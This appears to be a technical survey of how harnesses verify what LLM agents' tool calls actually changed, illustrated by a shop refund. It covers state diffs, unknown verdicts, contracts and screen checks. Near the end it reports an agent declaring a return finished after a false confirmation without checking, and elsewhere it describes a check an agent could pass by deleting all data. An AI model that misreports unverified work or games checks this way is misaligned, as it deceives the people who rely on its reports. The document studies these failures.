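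A matching hash confirms all four lines of the refund check at once. This suits a benchmark, where the starting data and the request are chosen in advance. A shop has no stored answer for a request that just came in. It would have to produce one, perhaps by applying the refund rules to a copy of the order.

The golden state also works poorly when several outcomes are acceptable. Li and colleagues kept only tasks with a single correct final state. To include tasks with several, they would need to store every acceptable state, and the number can grow quickly. If the shop may refund to a card or as store credit, leave the support ticket open or close it, and send the return label by email or by post, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 correct final states.

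Assertions handle this more easily when the acceptable outcomes differ in only one field, because the check's writer can drop or loosen the condition on that field. Agent-Diff can match part of a text, so a check can require that a message mention the lamp without specifying the exact wording. But each dropped or loosened condition lets some errors through. For example, a check with no condition on the amount would accept the $52 refund.

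Assertions are less convenient when the agent may choose between whole courses of action. In Agent-Diff, every one of a task's assertions must hold. If the shop would accept either a refund or a replacement lamp, the check would need two complete sets of assertions, each with its own list of permitted changes, and a rule that satisfying either set is enough.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes writing the acceptable outcomes as a set from the start, so that any member satisfies the contract. The set can include a justified refusal or an escalation. For the lamp, one acceptable outcome might be the $40 refund, and another might be no refund and an open request to a manager. A check that accepted only the refund would fail an agent that had correctly asked for help. Song supports the method with worked examples, not a controlled experiment, so it's unclear how much effort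 it would take to write such sets for a large system.

### Why a verdict needs a third value

Every line of the check depends on a read, and reads can fail. Song distinguishes four results of a lookup so that missing evidence doesn't count as a negative answer. For the refund, the four results would lead to different verdicts on line 1.

| Result of the read | In the shop | Verdict on line 1 |
|---|---|---|
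| Resolved | The lookup returned a refund row | Holds |
| Empty match | The lookup worked and found no row | Fails, but only if the source would already show a new refund |
| Lookup error | The query timed out | Unknown |
| Stale | The data are from before the refund call | Unknown |

Song's example of the mistake is an agent that assumes a facility has no capacity because the facility's database timed out. A programmer can easily make the same mistake by writing a lookup function that returns an empty list when the query fails. Line 1 then counts zero refunds, the verdict is "fails", and the harness may pay the customer again. Mansoor and colleagues therefore allow a retry only if the verifier has established that the postcondition is false, and never while the answer is unknown.

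In line 4, the same function causes the opposite error. If the harness can't read the kettle's records and stores "no changes found", the frame condition passes even if those records were damaged. Recording "could not read" as "not there" causes a false alarm when the check requires something to exist, and a miss when it requires something to be absent.

The harness also has to combine the verdicts on the separate lines. Gao's rule for this is:

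- The whole check holds if every required condition is established.
- It fails if at least one violation is established.
- Otherwise, it is unknown.

The check fails if the harness finds two refunds for the lamp, even if it can't read the kettle's records, because nothing in those records could make the double refund correct. If it finds one correct refund for the lamp but can't read the kettle's records, the result is unknown.

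Gao compared this rule with a simpler check that tested only whether the agent had reached the goal. Of 30 completed runs in simulated environments, the full check passed 23, failed two and left five unknown. The simpler check marked all seven of the others as failures. The five unknown runs came from tasks in which the agent was supposed to ask for clarification and no trusted reply was available. The software could read the state, but the correct document depended on the missing reply. A verdict can therefore be unknown because the expected value is missing, in which case reading the state again won't help. Gao also suggests reporting results as a range, which here would run from 23 of 30 (77%) if the unknown runs count as failures to 28 of 30 (93%) if they count as successes.

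Unknown verdicts can be common. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested their contracts on the tools in tau2-bench, 96 of 180 clauses were untestable because none of the test calls reached the state the clause described. They keep these clauses in the totals, but a tool still counts as conforming if at least one clause could be tested and none failed. This is reasonable for an audit that reports the untested clauses alongside the result. It would be risky for the refund, because one correct row would be enough to pass the check even if the kettle's records were never read. Gao's rule is safer for deciding whether an agent may continue.

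### What may enter the trusted record

A harness can use verdicts to control what the agent treats as true. ToolGate, by Liu and colleagues, does this through its record of trusted facts. Call the record at step k S_k. (This S is the harness's record, whereas Mansoor and colleagues use S for the environment itself.) When tool t returns the result r_t, ToolGate computes an acceptance value A_t and then the next record:

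A_t = 1 if (S_k, r_t) ⊨ Q_t and wf(r_t); otherwise A_t = 0

S_{k+1} = Update_t(S_k, r_t) if A_t = 1; otherwise S_{k+1} = S_k

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", Q_t is the tool's postcondition, and wf(r_t) means that the result has the right format. ToolGate adds a result to the record only if the result has the right format and, together with what the record already contains, satisfies the postcondition. Otherwise, ToolGate discards the result so that the agent doesn't reason from it.

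This keeps bad results out of the record, but the environment may have changed even when the record hasn't. Suppose the refund tool pays the customer and then returns a garbled reply. ToolGate rejects the reply, so the record still shows no refund. The precondition for a refund, that the customer hasn't had one, is still met, and the agent may pay again. If the tool instead returns a false "OK" without paying, the record shows a refund, so the precondition fails and the gate blocks the refund that the shop still owes.

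*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports the second kind of error in a similar gate, which blocked correct actions when its stored state was wrong. Both errors become less likely if the harness applies ToolGate's rule to a fresh read of the database instead of the tool's reply.

ToolGate improved results on benchmarks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 45.5% of a set of repository management tasks, compared with 24.2% for an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls and 39.4% for the next-best method. But ToolGate also changes how the agent searches for tools and chooses between them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the postconditions contributed.

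### Duties that span several steps

Some requirements apply to a whole session rather than a single action. Barke and Murali list several, for example that an agent must authenticate a customer before retrieving the customer's order. A comparison of two snapshots can't express a rule about the sequence of actions, or a duty that the agent may fulfill at any time, such as "a refund request must eventually be answered".

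*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which covers such cases. Its contracts use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in this case the agent's tool calls. A contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption is true. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

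The duty to answer a refund request is a guarantee of this form:

G(request → F answer)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so at every point in the session, a request must be followed sooner or later by an answer. While the session runs, the contract has one of three values:

- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed and no later event can restore it, so the guarantee no longer binds the agent.
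- **FAIL:** the assumption has not failed in this way, and the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair.
- **ACTIVE:** neither of these has happened.

When the customer asks for a refund, the contract is ACTIVE. It stays ACTIVE while the agent looks up the order and reads the returns policy, and after the agent answers. If the session ends without an answer, the contract becomes FAIL. If the agent has answered, the contract is still ACTIVE when the session ends, which at that point means the agent has met its duties.

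ACTIVE therefore differs from "unknown" in a state check. Under ACTIVE, the harness may have complete information about what has happened so far, and only the agent's next actions are uncertain.

A guarantee with "eventually" can't fail before the session ends, because the answer could still come in a later step. Just before the end, ContrAgent sends the agent a message about any pending duty. A stricter version replaces F ("eventually") with X ("at the next action"). ContrAgent then sends the agent the required next action and rejects any other proposal. That would be too strict for a refund request, since the agent should look at the order before it answers. A deadline of, say, five actions would be a compromise.

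ContrAgent tests tool calls, their arguments and their results, along with a few counters. If "answer" means a call to the email tool, the call could fulfill the duty even if the shop sent no email. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose rules can also refer to a tool's state at run time, but only in conditions on what must come before an action. For a duty that follows an action, a developer would do better to define "answer" as something the harness has read from the environment, such as a sent message in the customer's file.

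### After each action or once at the end

The form of a rule limits how early a check can detect a violation. If a rule says what must never happen, a check can detect a violation as soon as an action breaks the rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that for such rules, if the assumption is true, monitoring a run as it happens finds a violation if and only if a replay of the finished run would, so waiting until the end would not catch any more violations. In the refund check, the limit of one refund and the ban on other changes are rules of this kind, but the harness can test the requirement that a refund exist only once the agent has called the refund tool or declared the task finished.

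Suppose the agent takes five actions: it looks up the order, issues the refund, updates the support ticket, emails the customer and closes the ticket. If it refunds the kettle instead of the lamp, a check after the second action finds one wrong row. A check at the end finds the same wrong row, but by then the agent has also closed the ticket with a false statement in it. A person can correct the ticket, but can't unsend the email telling the customer about a lamp refund that doesn't exist.

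Even the earlier check runs after the refund has been paid. Xiao and colleagues note that withholding a tool's result from the agent doesn't undo what the tool did. Only a test before the call can prevent the error, and it needs a rule that the proposed call would break. With a refund limit of $42, ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund, but it would allow a $40 refund for the wrong item unless another rule covered the item.

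Agent-Diff and Thinkingbox both check the state only once, after the agent has finished. Agent-Diff tasks require at least 5.3 API calls on average and up to 24, although many of these only read data. Thinkingbox tasks average 4.4 actions for the retailer and 8.8 for hotel bookings. A single final check does no harm in a benchmark because nobody uses the data afterward, but a company that did the same with live data would often have no other warning that a run had failed. In 67% of the failed Thinkingbox runs, the agent had made at least one state-changing call, the last tool response contained no explicit error, and the agent ended the conversation normally.

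Checking after every action is also difficult, because correct work often passes through states that look wrong. Barke and Murali describe a coding agent whose sub-agents reorganize a repository in different orders, so it's hard to find one condition that should hold at every intermediate point. In the shop, an exchange might consist of a refund followed by a new order. A check for the finished exchange would fail between the two, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. A check after each action therefore needs a smaller postcondition for that action alone, such as one correct refund after the refund call and one sent message after the email call.

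However, small checks can lack context. *Cordon* (2026) points out that some side effects can be judged only from evidence spread over several earlier steps. For example, whether a refund for the lamp is right depends on the price in the order and the customer's message about which item was broken, and neither is in the refund row. The harness has to save such facts as they appear so that the check can use them.

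A final check has more of this context, but it compares only two points in time. If an agent made a private file public and later made it private again, the settings in the two snapshots would be identical, even though somebody could have copied the file while it was public. The final state may also be the same whether a manager approved a refund before or after the agent issued it.

Xiao and colleagues measured how often runs with a correct final state break procedural rules, using recorded tau2-bench runs by Claude 3.7, an older model. Depending on the domain, the model reached the correct final state in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, but there was no task where it also followed every procedural rule all four times. This result is largely due to one fairly minor rule, against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which 97% to 99% of the successful runs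 broke. But a check of the final database could not have detected even a serious procedural violation, such as issuing a refund before approval.

For the shop, it makes sense to run a small check after each call that writes data, then run the full state diff and check the list of pending duties at the end. These final checks should run before the agent tells the customer the refund has gone through, so a failure can still stop the message.

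## Where the checks come from and how they are tested

An engineer can write the four lines of the refund check for each tool, a model can write them from the customer's request, or software can derive them from the tool's documentation and past runs.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Documentation, business rules, knowledge of the database | A small program for each tool | The engineer overlooks a case or tests something easier than the real requirement |
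| Model, from the request | The user's instruction and a list of tools | Conditions for this one task | The instruction is ambiguous, or the model writes a condition that is too weak |
| Software, from tool evidence | Documentation, input format, past runs | Conditions for every use of the tool | The documentation is wrong, or the past runs lack a case or contain the tool's own faults |

A shop would probably need more than one source of checks. The limit of one refund per item applies to every order, so an engineer can write it once. But only the customer's message shows that the lamp was the broken item, so that part of line 2 has to come from the request.

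### Checks that an engineer writes

Some checks in the contract files of Bellibatlu and colleagues come from sentences in a tool's documentation. For example, the documentation for a tau2-bench tool that adds data to a customer's phone line includes the requirement "Line status must be Active". The contract's author wrote a test that finds the line in the snapshot and checks that its status is "Active". Each such clause quotes and cites its source text, and a program confirms that the quotation appears at the cited place. This catches an invented or outdated source but not a misreading, because the author still has to interpret the sentence. The tool's two frame conditions had no source text, so the authors had to supply them.

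Other requirements are harder to turn into a test. Bhardwaj and colleagues built 69 tasks in areas such as law, finance and software, each with its own check. When a requirement seemed to need judgment, they replaced it with something a program can compute. For example, they replaced "the prose is readable" with an average of at most 25 words per sentence, which they admit is only a proxy.

A check made of sensible conditions can still pass when the agent has done the wrong thing. In one bookkeeping task, the agent had to repair a set of transactions that didn't balance. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would both be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the check didn't test for that. Bhardwaj and colleagues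 call such a check vacuous, and they fixed this one by also requiring that the original transactions still be there. A refund check that tested only whether every refund on an order was for the right amount would have the same fault, because it would pass if there were no refund.

### Checks that a model writes from a request

A model can write conditions much faster than an engineer, but somebody has to judge whether they are any good. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures of their quality. The researchers gave models such as GPT-4 descriptions of short programs and asked for postconditions.

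A postcondition is correct if it is true of every right outcome. Endres and colleagues approximated this by running a program known to be right on a set of test inputs and requiring the condition to hold each time. A postcondition is complete if it is false for wrong outcomes. To measure this, they had a model write many versions of the program, kept the distinct wrong ones, and calculated:

completeness = (wrong programs that break the condition on at least one test input) / (all wrong programs)

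The condition "true" holds whatever the program does, so it is perfectly correct and has a completeness of zero. "Order 1182 exists" would be nearly as useless for checking the refund. A developer who measured only correctness would favor weak checks like these. In a running system, an incorrect condition causes false alarms and an incomplete one causes missed errors.

The two goals often conflict. In one task, the program had to replace spaces with underscores, and runs of more than two spaces with a dash. When prompted for a full postcondition, GPT-4 tried to cover both rules and got it wrong. When prompted for a simpler one, it wrote that the result contains no spaces. This is correct, but a program that just deleted the spaces would also pass.

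Ambiguous requests cause further errors. Another program had to remove numbers with duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the programmer wanted 1, 3, 4, but the description could also mean keeping one copy of the 2. GPT-4 wrote a condition for each reading. The intended one required every number in the result to appear exactly once in the original list. It was still incomplete, since a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

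GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems, and those caught up to 81% of the wrong programs on average. Its postconditions also caught 64 past bugs in real Java projects. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old and most of the programs were short exercises.

*Beyond Code Generation* (He, Zhai and Pan, 2024) sorts postconditions into ten types and ranks most of them by the skill a model needs to write them. Tests that check a value's type or whether it exists are the easiest, while tests that it equals an expected value are among the hardest. For the refund, "the amount is a number" would be easy to write and "the amount equals the lamp's price" would be hard, but only the second would catch the $52 refund.

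Newer models make few errors when writing conditions, and the errors tend to be conditions that are too weak. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write preconditions and postconditions for the steps of 12 agent workflows, which covered fixing software bugs and answering questions about AI papers. They reviewed all 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors (2.5%), all of them conditions that were too weak. Correcting them didn't change any verdict on whether a workflow was consistent, but in a refund check, a weak condition might be the only one that could have caught a wrong payment. The error rate also excludes conditions the model should have written but didn't.

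Models can also read documentation consistently. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two sets of model sessions write contracts for the same tools. On tools new to the second set, the two versions gave the same verdict in 98 of 99 comparisons. But all the sessions used models from one family, so they may have misread the documentation in the same way.

### From an instruction to a chain of conditions

A user asks an agent for a result, which may take several actions to produce. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) describes a system that turns such a request into conditions for each action. The paper's example is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000."

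1. A model writes the goal as a logical predicate, a statement in a fixed form that a program can process. It records a money transfer with the recipient Alice, the amount 500, the threshold 1000 and the label "balance check".
2. Another model call turns the goal into a plan. Checking the balance has the postcondition "balance known". The transfer has "balance known" as its precondition and "transfer complete" as its postcondition, and requires the user's confirmation.
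3. Before each action, a program written in the logic language Prolog tests whether earlier steps have established the precondition. If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the program blocks the call and suggests checking the balance.

The example also shows how a plan can omit a condition from the goal. The goal contains the $1,000 threshold, but the transfer's precondition is only that the balance is known. If the balance were $300, the chain would still permit the transfer, and only the agent's judgment or the user's confirmation could stop it. A syntax check can't detect the omission because the plan is well formed.

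RefineAct also doesn't read the state after an action. After it approves a step and the agent carries it out, RefineAct adds the step's postcondition to its record as a fact. When the agent reports that the task is finished, RefineAct looks for "transfer complete" in that record, which can be wrong just as ToolGate's can. To check the actual state, a developer would have to connect each postcondition to a lookup, such as a search of the account for a $500 payment to Alice.

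Batole and colleagues tested the system on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The program sent back 27% of the 1,081 proposed actions for revision, and the agent then found an acceptable action for 68% of these. Tasks took 20 seconds longer on average.

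These gains are large, but they come from preventing bad actions, not from detecting failed ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini or the stronger o1, so a difference between models might explain part of the improvement. In finance tasks, 47% of runs still had a violation. Batole and colleagues suggest that the model may have missed some conditions in payments with several authorization steps.

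### Checks derived from documentation and past runs

Conditions derived from the request cover only one task. *Contract2Tool* instead derives a contract for each tool, which applies whenever an agent uses that tool. A model receives evidence about the tool, which can include past runs with the state before and after each call, and outputs the tool's preconditions, effects and risk level. Another program then translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary and rejects invalid entries.

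The experiment used 100 synthetic tools with known contracts. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's conditions that were correct with the share of the correct conditions that the model found. The first four rows are averages over several models, and the last row is for the best model alone.

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Whole contract exactly right |
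|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The same plus input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The same plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and past runs (Claude Opus 4.8) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Documentation was excellent evidence for preconditions but poor evidence for effects, which matter more when checking the state after an action. For example, several models inferred from it that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one specific event. Past runs did show the identifier, because it appeared in the state after the call.

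Past runs also help when the model stays the same. The researchers used the contracts to decide which tool an agent should see next. Claude Opus 4.8's contracts gave the right tool at 84.1% of steps when they were based on documentation alone, and at every step when the evidence included past runs. In full tasks, agents succeeded 98% of the time with these contracts and 99% with the known correct ones.

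This doesn't show that the contracts would work as state checks. An effect in this vocabulary is a label such as "event updated", with no expected date or amount. Nearly all the past runs succeeded in a simulated environment, so they contained few of the faults a check would need to detect.

Past runs also show only what a tool did, which may differ from what it should have done. If the refund tool had canceled the kettle's warranty in every recorded run, the software could learn this as a normal effect. Somebody should therefore check the derived effects against the documentation before the harness relies on them.

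### When a tool doesn't match its documentation

That comparison would often turn up differences. Bellibatlu and colleagues found at least one undisclosed mismatch between what the agent is told and what the tools do in each of the four benchmarks they audited. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, has 25 tools that change its state, and at least five don't behave as documented:

- According to its documentation, canceling a calendar event removes it from the calendar. The tool changes the event's status, but both tools that list events still return it.
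- A banking tool can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't turn this off again. It reports an update either way.
- The car rental tool includes the end time in its success message but doesn't save it.

The most serious case is MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records. When an agent submits a change, the tool replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code changes the records. The benchmark's paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader treats the reply as evidence that the change happened. The published success rates for such tasks, which run from 0% to 71%, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request. A check that read the patient's record would fail every time, even when the agent had done everything it could.

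A bug in a tool can also hide an error in a check. The phone tool in tau2-bench should refuse to add data to a suspended line, but somebody had disabled the code that enforces this. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs in which the agent suspended a line, added data and reactivated the line. The benchmark gave every run full marks, then failed them all once the tool was repaired. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses this sequence, so the experiment doesn't show that published scores are wrong. But a contract learned from such runs would treat the bug as correct behavior, while one written from the documentation would expose it.

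When the documentation and the tool disagree, either may need correcting. If the same line of a shop's check failed after every call, that would suggest such a disagreement, because an agent's mistakes would probably vary more. The developer should then fix the tool or the check rather than ask the agent to try again.

### How much code can check

Ordinary code can't check some conditions, no matter who writes it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, code could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions (89%), and the other 158 needed a judge model.

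The 1,302 include conditions with an exact definition, such as whether a value has the required structure in JSON, a standard data format. Wang and colleagues test these in Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Other conditions depend on something outside Lean, so an external program tests them, for instance by trying to connect to a web address. The 158 are conditions defined only in ordinary language, such as whether a run contains enough evidence that a software fix is comprehensive. In the shop, code can count the refunds for the lamp, but a judge might have to decide whether the email to the customer explains the delay clearly.

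The 89% comes from only two kinds of task, and many of the conditions concern information passed between steps, not the environment state. The figure also depends on how hard people try to find checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside four faults as impossible to detect by code, then found a way to detect each one. One was an invented version number for a software package, which a program could compare with a list of real releases. A program that catches one such fault may still not check the whole requirement.

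When a judge is necessary, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend requiring both the code and the judge to approve. Adding the judge can't increase misses, because any wrong result that passes both must have passed the code. It can increase false alarms, because the judge may reject a correct result. If either approval were enough, the judge could let through a refund that the code had rejected.

### Measuring a check's error rate

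A check can look reasonable and still miss many errors, so it should itself be tested. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure the miss rate, which is the share of wrong results that the check accepts, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of right results that it rejects. Both are needed because a check that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

An engineer who invents the test errors will mostly think of those the check already covers. To avoid this, the method keeps the check hidden from whatever creates the errors:

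1. Start with a result that is known to be right.
2. Alter it, either in a way that makes it wrong or in a harmless way that leaves it right. Programs make simple alterations, such as emptying a file. Models that have seen the task's purpose but not the check make subtler ones.
3. Label the altered result as right or wrong without consulting the check.
4. Run the check and count its errors.

A developer could copy the database after a correct refund, then change the item, duplicate the row or cancel the kettle's warranty. A harmless alteration might change the time of the last update.

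This method uncovered 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. Some checks accepted wrong results, two rejected right ones, and 11 reported that they couldn't run when they should have reported a failure. After repairs, the checks made no errors on the same test cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues then left the checks unchanged and tried a new kind of alteration, which kept a document's structure but removed its content.

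| Test cases | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to find and repair defects | 0 of 209 | 0 of 62 |
| New kind of alteration | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 35 |

The perfect score had shown only that the checks could handle errors their authors had already seen. In three of the 14 cases, a legal or privacy document had all the required headings with nothing under them. The authors had already fixed this fault in another check but not in these three.

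The labels need review too. In seven of the 21 apparent misses on the new alterations, the altered result was right. For example, one task banned fixed waiting times in software tests, and the alteration emptied the tests, which removed the waits.

Even on new errors, a perfect score is weak evidence if there are few test cases. When a check catches all n wrong results, the 95% interval that Bhardwaj and colleagues use for the miss rate has an upper limit of about 3.84 / (n + 3.84). That limit is 1.8% for 209 cases and 16% for 20. To show that the miss rate of its refund check is below 5%, a shop would have to test the check on at least 73 wrong results and catch them all. Those results should include kinds of error that nobody used to write or repair the check.

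## Reading the state in files, databases, APIs and screens

Testing a refund check on altered copies of a database measures how good the check's conditions are, but those copies are always readable and up to date. In a working shop, the harness may open an old version of a file, query a database server that lags behind the others, or take a screenshot before the page has loaded. Even a well-written check is then unreliable. The likely mistakes depend on where the application keeps its state and on who reads it.

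### Files

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to extend the returns period on its website from 30 to 60 days, which should change one line in a settings file. The harness can hash each file before and after the run and compare the two sets of hashes to list every file that the agent added, deleted or changed. The list should contain only the settings file. To see what changed inside that file, the harness needs a diff, which lists the added and removed lines and should show 60 in place of 30. The harness can also run the website's tests to check that the site now accepts a return after 45 days.

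All of these methods can mislead. If the harness builds its list of paths from the agent's edit commands, it will miss files that the agent changed through a shell command. The ordinary diff in Git, a version control program, omits untracked files, which often include private settings files. A hash can cause a false alarm because it changes even if a program has only rewritten the file with different line endings. Tests cover only the behavior somebody thought to test. Running them may also write files, so the harness should take the diff first.

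*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model investigates whether another agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. To keep the inspection from changing anything, the model may use only commands from a fixed list, and the harness rejects arguments that could run other commands. The harness also compares a hash of the stored data before and after the inspection. Reading the clipboard is permitted but disturbs the screen, so the system does it last. When a search for a file finds nothing, the system counts this as only weak evidence, because the file may be somewhere else.

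### Databases

The quickest check of a database is to count rows. If the refunds table had 5,210 rows before the agent acted and 5,211 afterward, the agent may have added one refund, or it may have deleted an old one and added two. The harness has to compare the rows' identifiers and field values to tell these cases apart.

Some tasks don't change the number of rows. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* gives the example of an agent that must mark all five unread invoice emails as read. The check fails if the agent leaves any of the five unread or changes any other message.

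The harness should read the database through its own connection rather than the tool's. A program can usually read its own changes before they are committed, or made permanent. If the refund tool adds a row and then crashes, the database may discard the row, even though a check through the tool's connection just before the crash would have found the refund.

The harness also has to query the right place. Sun and colleagues found that scripts a model wrote to inspect an application's data sometimes looked in the wrong location if the model hadn't examined the application first. For example, a query for refunds in a table that the shop stopped using last year would run without an error and return nothing.

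### APIs and the four ways response and state diverge

If another company handles the shop's payments, the harness may have no access to the database, but it can still use that company's API to read the record the agent has just written. After the call to issue the refund, the harness makes a separate call to list the refunds on the order.

Mansoor and colleagues use "effect channel" for the path through which an action changes the state, and "response channel" for the path through which the agent receives a report of that change. The table uses the lamp refund to illustrate the four ways they say these channels can diverge.

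| Divergence | Response to the refund call | Actual state | What a read straight afterward may find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | Timeout error | One $40 refund | The refund, or nothing if the service is still working |
| Delayed visibility | "OK" | One $40 refund | No refund |
| Partial success | "OK" | A refund record, but no payment to the customer | A record with the status "pending" |
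| Conflict with another writer | Error, because the order has changed | One $40 refund, issued by a colleague | A correct refund that the agent didn't issue |

Delayed visibility is the hardest of these for a state check, because the read returns wrong data. Many services keep several copies of their data to handle heavy use. If the refund call reaches one copy and the read reaches another that hasn't received the update, a correct refund causes a false alarm. Mansoor and colleagues suggest polling, which means repeating the read until the data settle. The verdict stays "unknown" until then. The harness also needs a time limit. If updates normally take up to ten seconds to appear, a limit of two seconds will produce many false alarms, while a limit of several minutes will keep the customer waiting whenever a refund has failed.

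To detect partial success, the harness has to read more than the refund record. A refund may involve creating a record, sending the money and adjusting the shop's accounts, and the service may stop after any of these steps.

In the conflict, the postcondition holds even though the agent's call failed. This is a good outcome for the customer, but if the shop wants to know whether the refund tool works, the harness also has to check who issued the refund. The other writer could just as easily have canceled the order or replaced the lamp, and then the refund may no longer be right.

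### Screens

When a program has no API, the agent has to click and type as a person would, and the simplest check is to compare screenshots from before and after the action. This can catch a common fault, in which the agent keeps repeating an action that has no effect. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,265 attempts at tasks on mobile devices in which 72.3% of the failures were timeouts caused by this repetition.

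VeriGUI is an agent trained to check each action against its own prediction. At every step, it outputs an action and a description of how the screen should change. At the next step, it compares the new screen with that description and outputs SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE. If the result is NO_CHANGE, it tries to diagnose the problem before acting again.

To create training examples of failure, the researchers showed the model an unchanged screen with a history that listed the agent's action as done. In a later stage of training, the model earned 1 point for a correct verdict, lost 0.5 points for judging a success to be a failure, and lost 2 points for judging a failure to be a success.

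Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model could recover from such failures. The recovery rate is the share of cases in which the model's next action was correct, and the loop rate is the share in which it repeated the failed action. The last two columns show the share of tasks completed in live environments, where failures arose naturally.

| Model | Recovery rate | Loop rate | Web tasks (MiniWoB++) | Phone tasks (AndroidWorld) |
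|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 3 billion parameters | 35.0% | 30.0% | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| VeriGUI, 3 billion | 51.1% | 24.3% | 35.6% | 12.6% |
| Original model, 7 billion parameters | 34.1% | 23.5% | 47.0% | 14.9% |
| VeriGUI, 7 billion | 52.5% | 15.6% | 59.7% | 25.1% |

Avoiding loops is easier than recovering. GPT-5.1 had a loop rate of 11.0%, but its recovery rate was only 21.9%, so it usually tried something different that was also wrong.

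Only part of VeriGUI's improvement comes from checking, because the training also taught the model to choose better actions. When the later training stage rewarded only correct actions, the smaller model had a recovery rate of 44.9%. Adding rewards for the verdict and the predicted effect raised it to 51.1%.

The artificial failures all left the screen unchanged. If the agent clicks the kettle's refund button instead of the lamp's, the screen does change, and the model has to detect that the new screen shows the wrong item. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their failure tests don't cover mistakes such as opening the wrong page.

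Desktop screens are also larger and more crowded than phone screens, which makes changes easier to overlook. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use a separate model call to compare the screens after each action. The researchers traced 61 of 223 failed tasks to this checker. In 43 of the 61, it misidentified what had changed, and in the other 18 it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

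Their alternative has three steps:

1. An ordinary program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel. It draws numbered boxes around the regions that differ and marks where the agent clicked.
2. A model describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as a clock that has moved on by a minute. It knows only the type and position of the action, so the agent's intention can't influence what it sees.
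3. The model receives the remaining changes and the intention, and judges whether the action worked.

In one example, the agent clicks a button to sort the browser's history by date. The program finds five changed regions. The model ignores the clock and describes the other four, including a new web address and a newly selected button. It concludes from these changes that the click worked.

The method raised the checker's accuracy from 80.39% to 87.50% in tests with one model, and failures traced to the checker fell from 61 of 223 to 27 of 199. Averaged over four models, the share of tasks completed rose by 5.94 percentage points on one desktop benchmark and 4.95 on another. Tasks took about 13% to 16% longer.

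Most of the gain came from separating description from judgment. With one of the models, the task success rate was 37.86% with the original checker, 38.13% with only the boxes added, 42.11% with only the separation added, and 44.83% with both. When Ma and colleagues gave the model the agent's intention during the description step, success fell by 1.38 percentage points, perhaps because this biased the description toward the intended result.

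### When nothing changes on the screen

An unchanged screen doesn't prove that an action failed. In the prompt for their checker, Ma and colleagues note that choosing a color in a drawing program may change nothing visible until the user draws a line. A new refund might appear out of view at the bottom of a long list, or only after somebody reloads the page. The harness may also have taken the screenshot too early.

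In such cases, "nothing changed" is a false alarm, and the agent's reaction can do more damage than the supposed fault. VeriGUI has no verdict for uncertainty, so an agent of this kind may press the refund button again. The checker's prompt instead lets it assume that the action worked. That is reasonable for a color but risky for a payment, because it could hide a real failure. When an action writes data, the harness should treat an unchanged screen as "unknown" and look up the stored record.

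### What a page shows and what the application stores

A screen can also change exactly as expected when the action has failed. The browser study behind the invoice example tested this with a benchmark called BreakingWeb. Six agents attempted 519 tasks on copies of well-known types of website, once on the normal site and once on a modified one. In one kind of modification, the site returned a false success message without changing the stored data. An agent could discover this by reading the data again, for instance by opening the shopping cart after adding an item.

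The agents often didn't check whether their actions had worked. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a false confirmation and reported the task as finished without looking at the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal site. Across all six agents, 354 of the 504 runs with false success messages (70%) failed, although the prompt had told the agents to verify that a task was complete before reporting it.

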